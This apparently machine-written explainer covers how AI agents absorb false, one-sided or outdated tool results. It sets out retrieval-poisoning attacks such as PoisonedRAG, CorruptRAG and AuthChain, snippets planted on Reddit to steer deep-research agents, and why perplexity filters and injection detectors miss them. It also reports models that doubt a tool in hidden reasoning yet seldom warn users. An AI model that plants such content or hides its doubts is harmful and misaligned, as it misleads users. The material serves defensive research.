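# Corrupted sources and one-sided search results in tool-using AI agents

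## How agents use outside information and what can be wrong with it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of steps toward a goal and carries them out with software tools, such as a search engine, a database, a code interpreter, or sometimes another model. The model's general knowledge comes from training text that stops at some date and doesn't include private information such as a company's sales records, so the agent depends on its tools for anything newer or private. A tool return is what a tool sends back when the agent calls it. If a tool return is false, or true but one-sided, the error can pass into the agent's answer or its actions, such as buying a ticket, and the user often sees only the end result.

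### One query, from search to answer

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for developers who want to connect Claude models to the web, includes an example in which a user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model searches for "claude shannon birth date" and receives Shannon's Wikipedia article, with its address, title, content and the date the site last changed. The model then answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites a passage from the article. The passage, as printed in the documentation, gives his dates of birth and death and breaks off before naming any town, so the visible citation supports the birth date but not the birthplace.

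The model also chooses whether to search. According to Anthropic, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and details about people or companies that may have changed, and answers from memory on settled facts and mathematics. It typically runs one to three searches to find a single fact, and can run ten or more to compare several companies or products.

Searching and reading are separate steps. For example, OpenAI's search tool lets a model run a search, open a page, or look for a passage within a page. An agent may therefore answer from a snippet, the few lines of text shown with a search result, without opening the page, even when the full text would have corrected the snippet. OpenAI also tells developers that a model often consults more pages than it cites, so a page can influence an answer without being cited.

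Between the query and the results sits the retriever, the component that picks the best-matching documents out of a data store. The data store is the collection that the tool searches: an index of the web for a search engine, perhaps a few thousand internal files for a company's assistant. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on such systems, write the standard design in two lines:

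R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }, for i = 1, …, N

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the query and D is a data store of N documents. An encoder, E, turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The function σ scores how close the query's list is to each document's list, and the retriever, R, keeps the k highest-scoring documents. The language model, F, then writes the answer, y, from the query, those documents and a prompt, P, containing the developer's instructions. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

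A search engine's relevance score measures how well a page matches the query, not whether the page is accurate. In a search for Shannon's birth date, a page with the wrong date scores about as well as a page with the right one, because both are about Shannon's birth. Commercial search engines also use signals such as a site's reputation, but these rate whole pages and sites and don't check individual statements.

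A RAG system typically searches a fixed collection once per question. A deep-research agent plans and runs many searches on the open web and writes a long report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) note in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that nobody can know in advance what queries such an agent will write. In both cases, a search system ranks documents and the model writes from those that ranked high.

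### A false record, a one-sided set, an old truth

What comes back can be wrong in three ways, and each can come about by attack or by accident.

A false record states something that was never true. In March 2026 the makers of a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials online. Multiple chatbots then listed the tracker among their top choices for a smart health bracelet, as Bi, Wang and colleagues recount in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026). In the best-known accidental case, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after picking up an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit.

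A one-sided result set leaves out the evidence for competing positions, though each document in it may be accurate. Suppose five trials have tested whether a supplement improves sleep, and two found a benefit while three found none. An agent whose search returns only accurate pages about the two successful trials will overestimate the evidence for a benefit. A seller can cause this by publishing many pages about the favourable trials. It can also happen without an attacker if the agent searches for "evidence that the supplement improves sleep".

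Omission also happens inside a single document. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes software that extracts only the main body of an office file and drops footers, footnotes and text boxes, which can hold limits, exceptions and disclaimers. In one example, the model summarises a manual without its pressure limit. An attacker can put the limit in the footer so that the software drops it, but presumably most limits in footers were put there by ordinary authors who thought they belonged there.

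An out-of-date record was once true but no longer is. Olaf Scholz used to be chancellor of Germany, and pages from his time in office are still online. An agent that relies on one of them will name the wrong person as the current chancellor. This can happen without an attacker whenever a tool works from stored copies. For example, OpenAI's search tool has a setting that limits the model to cached and indexed results. An attacker can get the same effect by putting a new date on an old page. A search result's date is weak protection, because an editor who fixes a typo can give the page a new date without correcting the outdated fact.

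A corrupted return is a tool return in which the content relevant to the answer is false, whether because of an attack or by accident. The invented tracker is one example, and the former chancellor is another, because "Scholz" is a false answer to the question of who is chancellor now. The term does not cover a one-sided result set, in which every sentence may be true.

### False data and hidden instructions

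Much of the security research on agents concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts a command into the model's input. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, distinguishes this from false information by classifying attacks in two ways. An attack can come directly from the user or indirectly through material the agent retrieves, and it can consist of instructions or data.

| | Direct: the user types it | Indirect: the agent retrieves it |
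|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions | Classic prompt injection: a user orders the model to play a character that has no rules | Indirect prompt injection: a recipe page includes an order to send bitcoin to a stranger |
| Malicious data | Persuasive adversarial prompt: a user makes up a story about a grandmother to coax out a forbidden recipe | Attack by content: a web page promises free flights for life in return for bitcoin |

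Schlichtkrull coined the term "attack by content" for attacks that place false, misleading or biased information where an agent will find it, without giving the agent any instructions. In his tests, all nineteen models passed most of the planted documents on to the user. Researchers at Google DeepMind make a similar distinction. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* describes a separate class of "semantic manipulation" traps, in which emotional or authoritative-sounding content skews an agent's conclusions.

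An instruction to an agent and a false claim can look similar in a text. Schlichtkrull gives two advertisements, both offering airline tickets for £100. One contains an instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other contains a promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. An agent looking for the cheapest fare should buy the second ticket if the promise is honest, but the advertisement would read the same if the seller were lying.

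Intent is just as hard to see in the text. Schlichtkrull sorts false documents into rumours that nobody designed to deceive, satire, disinformation, and "botbait", which people write specifically to fool AI agents. Some sellers on online marketplaces have already posted fake listings meant to fool automated buyers, with warnings to keep human readers away. A defence that depends on spotting malice covers only part of the problem, because satire can do as much damage as fraud once a search returns it.

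Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* that defences against prompt injection assume an attack arrives as an instruction. One detector, DataSentinel, plants its own instruction and raises an alarm when incoming text overrides it. A false claim that contains no instruction doesn't override the planted one, so it doesn't trigger the alarm.

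*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested Aegis, a memory system for agents that Karunanidhi's own company builds. Its four-stage screen caught about 83% of the hidden commands in a test of indirect prompt injection, but none of 360 plainly worded false statements. One of these was that a user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the user had 20. Nothing in the wording shows that this is false. To catch it, the screen would already have to know the number of playlists, and then the agent wouldn't need the memory. The result comes from one product, but this reasoning applies to any filter that examines only the text.

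*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found a similar pattern in source documents for machine-written compliance paperwork. The models resisted crude orders to override their instructions fairly well, but falsified facts got past most models nearly every time and past the most robust almost half the time. Those falsifications took the form of statements that a piece of information was wrong and needed changing, which is close to an instruction, so the line between Schlichtkrull's categories is not sharp.

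Planted claims sometimes fail to influence a model. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which comments stating that code had already passed an audit made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight models reviewing it. This may be because the models could read the code themselves. An agent looking up a birth date usually has no comparable evidence to inspect.

### The chance of a wrong output

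For false content to end up in the output, a tool has to return it and the agent has to adopt it, meaning that the agent presents it as its own answer or acts on it. The chance of a wrong output is the product of the two:

Pr(wrong output) = Pr(false content returned) × Pr(agent adopts it, given that it was returned)

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions on a topic where someone has planted a false page. The search returns the page for 60 of the questions, and the agent adopts the false claim in half of those cases, giving 30 wrong answers. A better filter that let the page through for only 10 questions would reduce the wrong answers to 5. If the agent were instead more careful and adopted the claim in only a tenth of the cases where it saw the page, it would give 6 wrong answers. Both changes together would reduce the number to 1.

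Zhang and colleagues use this product in their study of deep-research agents. The exact probability also includes a term for wrong outputs that occur when no tool returned the false content. The study could leave this term out because, in its experiments, reports mentioned the planted name only when the search had returned the planted text. The term can matter for out-of-date facts, since a model with old training data can name Scholz as chancellor even if no search result does.

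Experiments on the second factor report an adoption rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent gives false content as its own answer, among those in which a tool returned that content. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found a mean of 68% across 14 models for plausible false search results, so the second factor is not necessarily small. The rate varies with the model, the question and the wording of the false claim, so a rate from one experiment needs further testing before it is applied to another setting.

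A high adoption rate may only mean that the model didn't know the answers itself. Yang and colleagues therefore also report an override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. If a model can answer 50 questions unaided and gives the false answer on 20 of them after a corrupted return, its override rate is 40%.

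Bi and colleagues use "adoption" to mean that an agent provisionally accepts a false claim partway through its work. They record separately whether the claim is still in the final recommendation. An agent can accept a claim, look for independent evidence and then drop it. Yang and colleagues' adoption rate counts only what reaches the final answer.

In principle, the chance that one-sided search results skew an answer can be calculated the same way, by multiplying the chance that the search returns a one-sided set by the chance that the answer then leans the same way. This is harder to measure because there is no single false sentence to look for in the output.

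### Why an agent cannot simply distrust its tools

An agent that disregarded everything its tools returned would be safe from corrupted results, but it would not be very useful. Yang and colleagues asked models 418 factual questions, about two thirds of which had answers that change over time. Without search, the 14 models answered correctly 54.7% of the time on average. The six models tested with a search tool that returned correct information answered correctly 94.2% of the time.

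*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent the same and changed only what its search tool returned. The questions required facts from more than one page, and each answer was scored from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the correct one. The small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 when the tool returned faithful results, 22.3 when it withheld all evidence, and 4.7 when it returned passages from the wrong pages. Bad evidence was much worse than no evidence, though having no evidence still halved the score. The larger GPT-4o showed the same ordering, but both models are old by now and newer ones know more. The experiments also showed that rejecting bad evidence helps only when the agent's fallback answer is reliable, and people tend to give an agent a search tool for questions it can't answer reliably on its own.

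An agent also can't judge a page by whether it contradicts the agent's training. If a model's training text ends before Scholz left office, a page that correctly names his successor contradicts what the model learned, and so does a forged page that names someone else. A rule against accepting contradictions would reject both. Schlichtkrull writes that "persuadability is a feature, not a bug". An agent has to be open to correction by true pages, and the hard part is working out which pages are true.

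## How altered records get into search results

A false record reaches an agent only if someone writes it into a source that the agent's tools search and the search ranks it high enough to return. Most experiments on this subject skip the writing step. The researchers put false texts into a data store themselves, then measure how often the retriever returns them and how often the model repeats them.

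### Five planted texts among millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, described the attack that later studies use as their yardstick. They released it as a preprint in 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. The attacker picks some questions and a false answer to each, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and adds texts to the data store to make the system give those answers. In the notation of the standard RAG design, the attacker tries to maximise:

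Success rate = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[ F(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, D ∪ G), P) = aᵢ ]

Here M is the number of target questions, G is the set of planted texts, and aᵢ is the attacker's answer to question qᵢ. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the system gives that answer and 0 when it doesn't.

The retriever must return each planted text for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the text must lead the model to the attacker's answer when the model has nothing else to read (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict because a text that closely resembles the question may contain little about the answer, so Zou and colleagues built each text from two parts, one for each condition.

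The experiments covered two kinds of attacker. In the black-box setting, the attacker can neither inspect the retriever nor send it queries, so the text has to score well by resembling the question. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and can use them to tune the text for a higher similarity score. The white-box setting is realistic when a developer uses a publicly released retriever.

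The tests used 100 questions from each of three standard collections, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, whose data stores hold about 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. The researchers added five texts per question, and the retriever returned the five best matches. Across eight language models, the black-box attack produced the false answer for 88–99% of the questions. The white-box attack, which uses inside knowledge of the retriever, did little better and sometimes did worse. A larger store didn't prevent the attack, because passages about other subjects don't displace the added texts from the top results. With 21 million passages from Wikipedia, the black-box attack succeeded on 94–100% of the questions.

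Comparison attacks on Natural Questions show that neither getting planted text retrieved nor writing it to steer the model is enough alone. When the planted text was a copy of the question, the retriever always returned it, but the system gave the false answer only 3% of the time. Text optimised to steer the model was never retrieved and succeeded 2% of the time. Plain false passages, with nothing added to help the search find them, succeeded on 69% of the questions in Natural Questions and all of those in HotpotQA. Of these attacks, the plain passages are the closest to an honest mistake on a web page, although an honest mistake rarely appears in five agreeing passages.

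The main results come from a setup that favours the attacker, with five planted texts and five places in the search results. On Natural Questions, false texts took up 96% of those places. When the retriever returned 50 texts on HotpotQA, about a tenth of them false, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of the questions. The attack was also weaker against an agent that wrote its own search queries, succeeding on 72% of Natural Questions, 58% of HotpotQA and 52% of MS MARCO. Presumably the agent's queries didn't match the wording the attacker had prepared for.

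Routine testing would probably miss such an attack. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attacker hadn't targeted. In the black-box setting, planted texts appeared in the results for 0.3% of these questions and changed none of the answers.

### One text per question

Planting five agreeing texts takes more work than planting one and is easier to notice. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) add that five planted texts usually outnumber the true ones. They checked 50 ordinary queries from Natural Questions and found that for most of them, fewer than three of the top five results supported the correct answer. An attacker who plants a single text needs the model to base its answer on one false document over several others.

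Their attack, CorruptRAG, uses a text that presents the correct answer as out of date. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a different attack, AuthChain, which targets multi-hop questions, whose answers depend on several connected facts. AuthChain uses one document that covers the whole chain of facts and cites an institution in support. Both studies also ran PoisonedRAG with only one text per question. The table shows success rates in per cent, as ranges across the language models in each study, for attackers without access to the retriever.

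| Attack | False texts per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, original tests | 5 | 88–97 | 93–99 | 89–96 |
| PoisonedRAG, in the CorruptRAG tests | 1 | 52–69 | 60–83 | 55–69 |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | 85–97 | 84–98 | 85–96 |
| PoisonedRAG, in the AuthChain tests | 1 | 44–67 | 49–69 | 25–57 |
| AuthChain | 1 | 74–81 | 85–90 | 74–85 |

A single text written for the purpose did almost as well as five, but the studies used different models, so the rows are only roughly comparable. All of the models are now old, which matters less for retrieval because it doesn't depend on the language model. The retriever returned AuthChain's one document for 91–98% of the questions.

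Chang and colleagues took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory and supplied true and false documents in equal numbers. GPT-4o gave the false answer 18% of the time, and 56% of the time when the false documents also carried an institution's endorsement and a recent date. Three rounds of related discussion beforehand lowered AuthChain's success rate with GPT-3.5 from 74–90% to 54–61%, possibly because the discussion contained evidence for the right answer.

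A language-model detector for malicious text caught 95% of prompt injections on Natural Questions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts. It also wrongly flagged 20% of harmless texts.

### Who can write to the source

All of these rates assume that the attacker has already placed the text in the data store. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech, who studied deep-research agents, call RAG poisoning largely theoretical because outsiders rarely have write access to the collections that RAG systems search. Zou and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because many stores copy public sources. They cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. They also mention that insiders could add false texts to a company's private store. Chang and colleagues worked with public collections and leave open how well AuthChain would do against a store with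 strict access controls.

It is easy to publish a page on the open web but hard to get a search engine to return it. Companies spend more than $80 billion a year on search engine optimisation, the business of making pages rank higher. Adding text to a page that already ranks high avoids most of that difficulty, and anyone can contribute to many of these pages.

Some sellers appear to be doing this already. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of Reddit's biohacking forum say that peptide and hormone-therapy companies have been covertly posting there so that chatbots pick up the posts. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a suspected example, in which an apparently ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol, included screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses,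 and added a link to the app after people had commented. The moderators deleted the post, which they believe the app's makers wrote. Reddit responded that it has been detecting and removing manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that they are human.

### Public pages that keep coming back

In the Cornell Tech study, which first appeared in May 2026, the attacker has only the powers of an ordinary member of the public. The attacker can add text to an existing page of user-generated content, such as a Reddit thread, but doesn't control the search engine or the model and doesn't know what the user will ask. The attacker tries to get an invented product or service into the agent's report.

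Zhang and colleagues chose 230 questions that were likely to bring up user-generated pages and for which a manipulated answer could do harm. A language model then rephrased these into more than 4,000 queries. The experiments used 176 queries on 11 randomly sampled topics, including cancelling Xfinity internet service, choosing a cryptocurrency, finding Mexican food near Austin, and finding a dating app for divorced men over 50.

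The researchers ran the queries through three open-source agents, each using Google results and the model GPT-4o-mini. STORM simulates conversations from several perspectives, running new searches in each, and retrieved about 28 pages per query. Co-STORM has several agents discuss the topic together and retrieved about 12. OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics and retrieved about 6. User-generated pages made up 17–23% of what the agents retrieved, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit.

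An altered page can affect a whole topic only if agents retrieve it repeatedly. In the study, a page counts as recurring if an agent retrieves it for at least two queries on the same topic. Co-STORM had 54 recurring user-generated pages, STORM had 163 and OmniThink had 40. Each agent had at least one such page in at least 10 of the 11 topics. The most frequently recurring page was retrieved for 48% of the queries on its topic. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 recurring pages, so a single edit to one of those pages could reach users of both.

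The number of recurring pages varied widely by topic. In STORM, Xfinity cancellation had 48, while weight-loss supplements had one, perhaps because health authorities' websites dominate those results. The overall figures describe requests for advice and recommendations, which the researchers selected because they tend to lead to forum threads. A question about the capital of France would lead to fewer. But on topics that hardly anyone covers, a planted page may have few competitors.

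For commercial agents, the researchers could see only the pages that a report cited. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations, and 19 of its reports on cancelling Xfinity cited the same YouTube video. OpenAI Deep Research cited three user-generated pages in 176 reports, or 0.4% of its citations. OpenAI's agent probably filters its sources by quality, but a page it read without citing could still have influenced a report.

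### Thirteen added words

The researchers' software sat between the agent and the search engine, so they posted nothing on the live web. When the search returned a chosen page, the software added a short promotional text to that page's snippet. If the search didn't return the page, the agent didn't see the added text. This text was about 13 words long, compared with about 25 for an ordinary snippet. In one run, a 15-word sentence about an invented dating app called SilverPath was enough to make Co-STORM call the app the top choice for divorced men over 50.

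The first three rows of the table show results when the researchers altered one page per query, and the last two when they altered up to three.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the product, when the search returned the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report named the product, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
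| Up to three altered snippets: named, when returned | 61.9% | 52.4% | 41.7% |
| Up to three altered full threads: named, when returned | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |

The study's headline figure of 38–51% comes from the second row, which shows how often reports named the product when the search had returned the altered page. Across all runs, the rate was 22–37%. For Co-STORM, multiplying the first two rows (0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307) gives the value in the third.

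Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker's main obstacle is getting the altered page into the search results, and that persuading the agent is easier. This is true of citations in Co-STORM, which cited the page every time the search returned it. It is less true of mentions, because in all three agents the search was more likely to return the page than a returned page was to lead to a mention.

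The researchers also varied the length of the added text on the Xfinity topic. About eight words were enough to get the altered page cited in most reports when the search returned it, but only 15–43% of those reports mentioned the invented service by name. At 13 words, mentions rose to 50–72%. Co-STORM and STORM came close to their highest rates at about 20 words, roughly one sentence. OmniThink showed no clear trend. It keeps only the three passages that best match each section of its report, so extra words don't help if it never selects the passage.

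Giving the agents full threads instead of snippets weakened the attack only moderately. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of Reddit threads that were typically 1,000 words long, so the false text was at most 4% of everything retrieved. When an altered thread was returned, the mention rate was 9 to 12 percentage points lower than with three altered snippets. The end of a thread is the worst position for an attacker, because some agents cut off long pages before reaching it.

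When the search returned the altered page, STORM's reports always named an invented roadside-assistance company but never named an invented cryptocurrency. The company may have been more believable because an unknown towing firm is a more ordinary thing to recommend than an unknown coin. Each topic had only 11 to 33 queries, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The citations in an altered report don't always lead back to the false text. In one OmniThink report, a sentence praising the tacos at Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant near Austin, cited the websites of two real competitors. The altered Reddit thread appeared elsewhere in the source list. A Co-STORM report attached the planted claim to genuine data. It correctly gave the share of users who had found a drug less effective, then added that some of them had switched to the invented alternative.

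The simulation favors the attacker by always putting the added words in the snippet. A real search engine chooses which part of a page to quote and might leave them out. Moderators might also delete a comment before a search engine indexes it. GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than current models, so the mention rates may not carry over to newer agents. Whether the same pages recur depends more on the search engine than on the model, and Gemini's citations show the same pattern.

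### Tests of blocking and filtering

The simplest defence is to block sites where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues removed eight such sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM's search results. The average number of pages per query fell from 12.5 to 10.2 because the agent didn't run extra searches to replace the removed pages. An automated grader's average score for the reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

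The study nevertheless concludes that none of its defences stops the attack without making reports worse. For blocking, that conclusion depends on losses the scores may not capture, such as first-hand accounts of a product or local knowledge of restaurants. Blocking may be worth those losses for many questions. A short blocklist also misses some sites. Some of the unaltered reports on Xfinity cited the company's own customer forum, which was not on the list, and an attacker who broke into an ordinary blog would also get past it.

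A finer approach is to have a language model screen each page before the agent uses it. The researchers did not measure how accurate this would be, but they estimated that screening only user-generated pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and screening every page would add 33–61%. They call screening prohibitively expensive, which seems too strong for the lower range. Their other objections are more serious. Nobody has a labelled collection of planted and genuine posts to train a cheaper filter on, and any filter would sometimes discard honest posts that happen to recommend a brand.

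Human moderators have the same difficulty. Tingwei Zhang, the study's lead author, told 404 Media that a moderator can't reasonably ban a restaurant recommendation just because it might mislead a language model.

The researchers tested filters based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Such filters discard text with high perplexity, which works against attacks that produce garbled strings. The test compared 300 altered snippets with 300 ordinary ones of similar length. Three methods scored between 0.62 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The altered snippets were more fluent and had lower perplexity than the ordinary ones because a language model had written the additions, so a standard filter would discard genuine posts first. Zou and colleagues had also found that perplexity could not reliably separate their planted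 texts from clean ones.

In their last test, Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of manipulation in the finished report. They compared each altered report with an unaltered report on the same query, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical in meaning. These pairs averaged 0.86–0.89, while pairs of unaltered reports on the same topic averaged only 0.72–0.80. An altered report therefore doesn't stand out by its overall content, since a recommendation for one invented product changes only a sentence or two. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the unaltered pairs could answer different queries, so repeated unaltered runs of the same query would have been a fairer baseline. Detection would also be harder for a working filter, which wouldn't have an unaltered report to compare against. Comparing the retrieved documents with one another avoids that problem but requires enough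 independent documents on the question.

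## Why models accept false results

An agent that receives a page with false information can still reject it, for example because the model learned the right answer in training. But tests since 2024 show that models often repeat the false answer, even on questions they answer correctly without a tool.

### Memory against a retrieved document

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between what a model learned in training and what it reads in a document or tool result. Older models tended to answer from their training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) cites a 2021 experiment by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in which models strongly favored answers learned in training, even when the passage they were given contained a different one.

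In 2024, Wu and colleagues gave six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each question came with one document, in which the researchers sometimes altered the answer by a small or large amount. When the models had answered correctly without the document, GPT-4o switched to the document's false answer 60.8% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. When the document was right and the model had been wrong, both switched to the right answer about 90% of the time, so Claude Opus resisted false documents much better than GPT-4o without making less use of true ones.

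Models were less likely to accept larger errors. For example, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It changed its answer to 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but stayed with 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Models were also less likely to follow a document when they were more confident in their own answer, by 1 to 4.5 percentage points for every 10 points of extra probability they assigned to that answer.

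Wu and colleagues used this to correct the model's answers. They had the model answer with and without the document, ranked its confidence in each answer against its usual confidence in that setting, and kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also kept a wrong answer despite a correct document more often (8.5%, up from 2.1%). The method needs the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't release.

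### Plausible, fictitious and unrelated answers

In *ClashEval*, the researchers gave the model the document. Yang and colleagues at Seoul National University instead tested agents that write their own searches. Their September 2026 study uses 418 questions from FreshQA, which labels each question by how fast its answer changes. The answers to 147 of them never change, 127 change slowly and 144 change fast.

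The agents could search as often as they liked and received up to five results per search. Each time, before the agent saw the results, another language model rewrote them to support a false answer that the researchers had chosen in advance. If no result addressed the question, the rewriting model added the false answer to the most relevant one.

The table gives averages across 14 models for the three kinds of false answer, with examples for the question "Who is chancellor of Germany?"

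| False answer | Example | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Fictitious | Teslan Fengrave, an invented name | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Unrelated | 11, the answer to a different question | 12.6% | 6.6% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted plausible answers least often (41.1%) and GPT-5.4 nano most often (83.4%). Agents adopted fictitious answers more often than unrelated ones, perhaps because an unfamiliar name, unlike the number 11, could belong to a new chancellor. They still gave the unrelated answer in about one run in eight.

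Without a tool, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading altered search results, several of them instead named Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 but did not orbit. No news could have changed the correct answer, so there was little reason to treat the models' training as out of date on this question.

Yang and colleagues ran similar tests with two other tools: a sub-agent, which is a second model that summarises a document for the first, and a program that runs code. Plausible errors had adoption rates of 40.1% with the sub-agent and 35.5% with the code tool, and override rates of 26.8% and 33.5%. In the code test, which used arithmetic problems, agents accepted 56.3% of altered numbers that kept the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. They accepted far more errors in logarithms than in additions,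 which are easier to check.

Acceptance also depended on whether the code tool or the user supplied the false number. Six models adopted altered numbers 40.2% of the time when the code tool returned them and 1.8% of the time when the user's message contained them. Part of this gap may come from the prompt, which in the tool version included an instruction to use the tool to solve the problem. Altered search results had about the same effect whether they came from a tool or the user's message (75.4% and 77.4%).

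The researchers also tried harder tasks. On questions that require two to four linked facts, three models had an average override rate of 47.3%. On multiple-choice questions about long documents, where the agent saw only a sub-agent's report, the override rate was 91.9%. This figure is less alarming than it looks because the models had answered only 40% of these four-option questions correctly without the report, so many of the "known" answers were probably guesses.

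### Stronger and newer models

Most of the 14 models are small or inexpensive, so Yang and colleagues gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models, using plausible false answers. The last column shows the chance of a wrong output, calculated by multiplying the first two columns.

| | False answer returned | Adopted when returned | Override rate | Adopted, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
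| GPT-5.4 | 83.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.0% | 59.3% | 33.3% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.2% | 49.2% | 40.0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 48.9% | 34.9% | 49% |

All four models adopted the false answer about half the time when they received it. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest adoption rate but one of the lowest totals because it received the false answer least often. Presumably, it answered more questions from memory. With 90 questions, the differences between models are too small to rank them. The uncertainty range for Sonnet 5's override rate is 14% to 55%. A question counted as known after one correct unaided attempt.

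These models are no longer the newest. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) lists release dates of March 5, 2026 for GPT-5.4, September 1 for Claude Fable 5.1 and September 3 for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the two September models. They may accept fewer false results, since larger models in the Seoul study generally had lower adoption rates, though not for every tool. Letting a model reason at length before answering also helped, lowering Qwen3-235B's search adoption rate from 75.7% to 57.7%.

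*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, November 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models on professional-level questions in psychology, economics and health that every model had already answered correctly at least 80% of the time. When given a document arguing for a wrong answer, the models chose that answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 did so less often than the other three. The models resisted best on an older benchmark whose false claims are openly absurd, so a high score on that kind of test is weak evidence that a model will resist plausible errors.

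### When it is reasonable to defer to a tool

A model with no information about an event has no better option than to repeat the search result or decline to answer. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave six models passages containing planted false answers about news events and told them to resolve any conflict by giving the answer they believed correct. GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer to 42.7% of questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, which its training could have covered, and to 92.0% of questions about events after its training. Without a passage, the models could answer at most a tenth of the later questions.

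The override rate deals with this problem by counting only questions that the model can answer alone. But it can't show on its own that deferring was a mistake, because a sensible policy would also lose some correct answers. Suppose that on some class of questions the search is right with probability t and the model's memory with probability m, and that their errors are independent. If exactly one of them is right, following the search is the better bet when

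t(1 − m) > m(1 − t), which simplifies to t > m.

Suppose an agent's search is right 95% of the time and its memory 80% of the time. Then only the search is right on 19% of questions, and only the memory is right on 4%. The agent should follow the search when the two disagree, even though it will give wrong answers to the 4% of questions that only its memory had right. If its memory is right 99% of the time, as it might be for famous facts, the agent should keep its own answer.

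A well-judged agent would override its memory much less often on settled facts than on changing ones. Across the 14 models in the Seoul study, however, the pooled override rate was 53.9% for facts that never change and 56.1% for those that change fast. Gemini 3.7 Flash did override its memory less often on facts that never change (17.4% versus 34.4%), but GPT-5.4 nano did so more often (86.3% versus 66.1%). The small pooled difference is better evidence of overreliance than the 68.0% adoption rate.

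*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) found that four small instruction-tuned models deferred to a tool almost regardless of whether it was right. The study recorded whether the model's memory and the tool were each right or wrong on 542 factual questions. The models kept a correct answer against a wrong tool in only 6.5–17.1% of cases, and they followed a correct tool in 86.0–93.1%. When both sources were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer in 78.4–86.0% of cases. The models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so these rates don't carry over to frontier models.

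### Doubts that don't reach the user

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, often where users don't see it. Yang and colleagues examined this reasoning in runs where the agent adopted a plausible false answer. In the search test, the reasoning of two Qwen models included a reference to a conflict or a problem with the results in 49.9% and 59.3% of these runs, and the correct answer in 17.6% and 28.5%. In the arithmetic test, it included a reference to a conflict in about nine runs out of ten and the correct value in about two thirds.

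Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content warned the user that the tool's output might be wrong. Muse Glimmer-30B gave most of these warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%. Mentions of conflict were less common for GPT-5.4 mini and nano, but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave out doubts.

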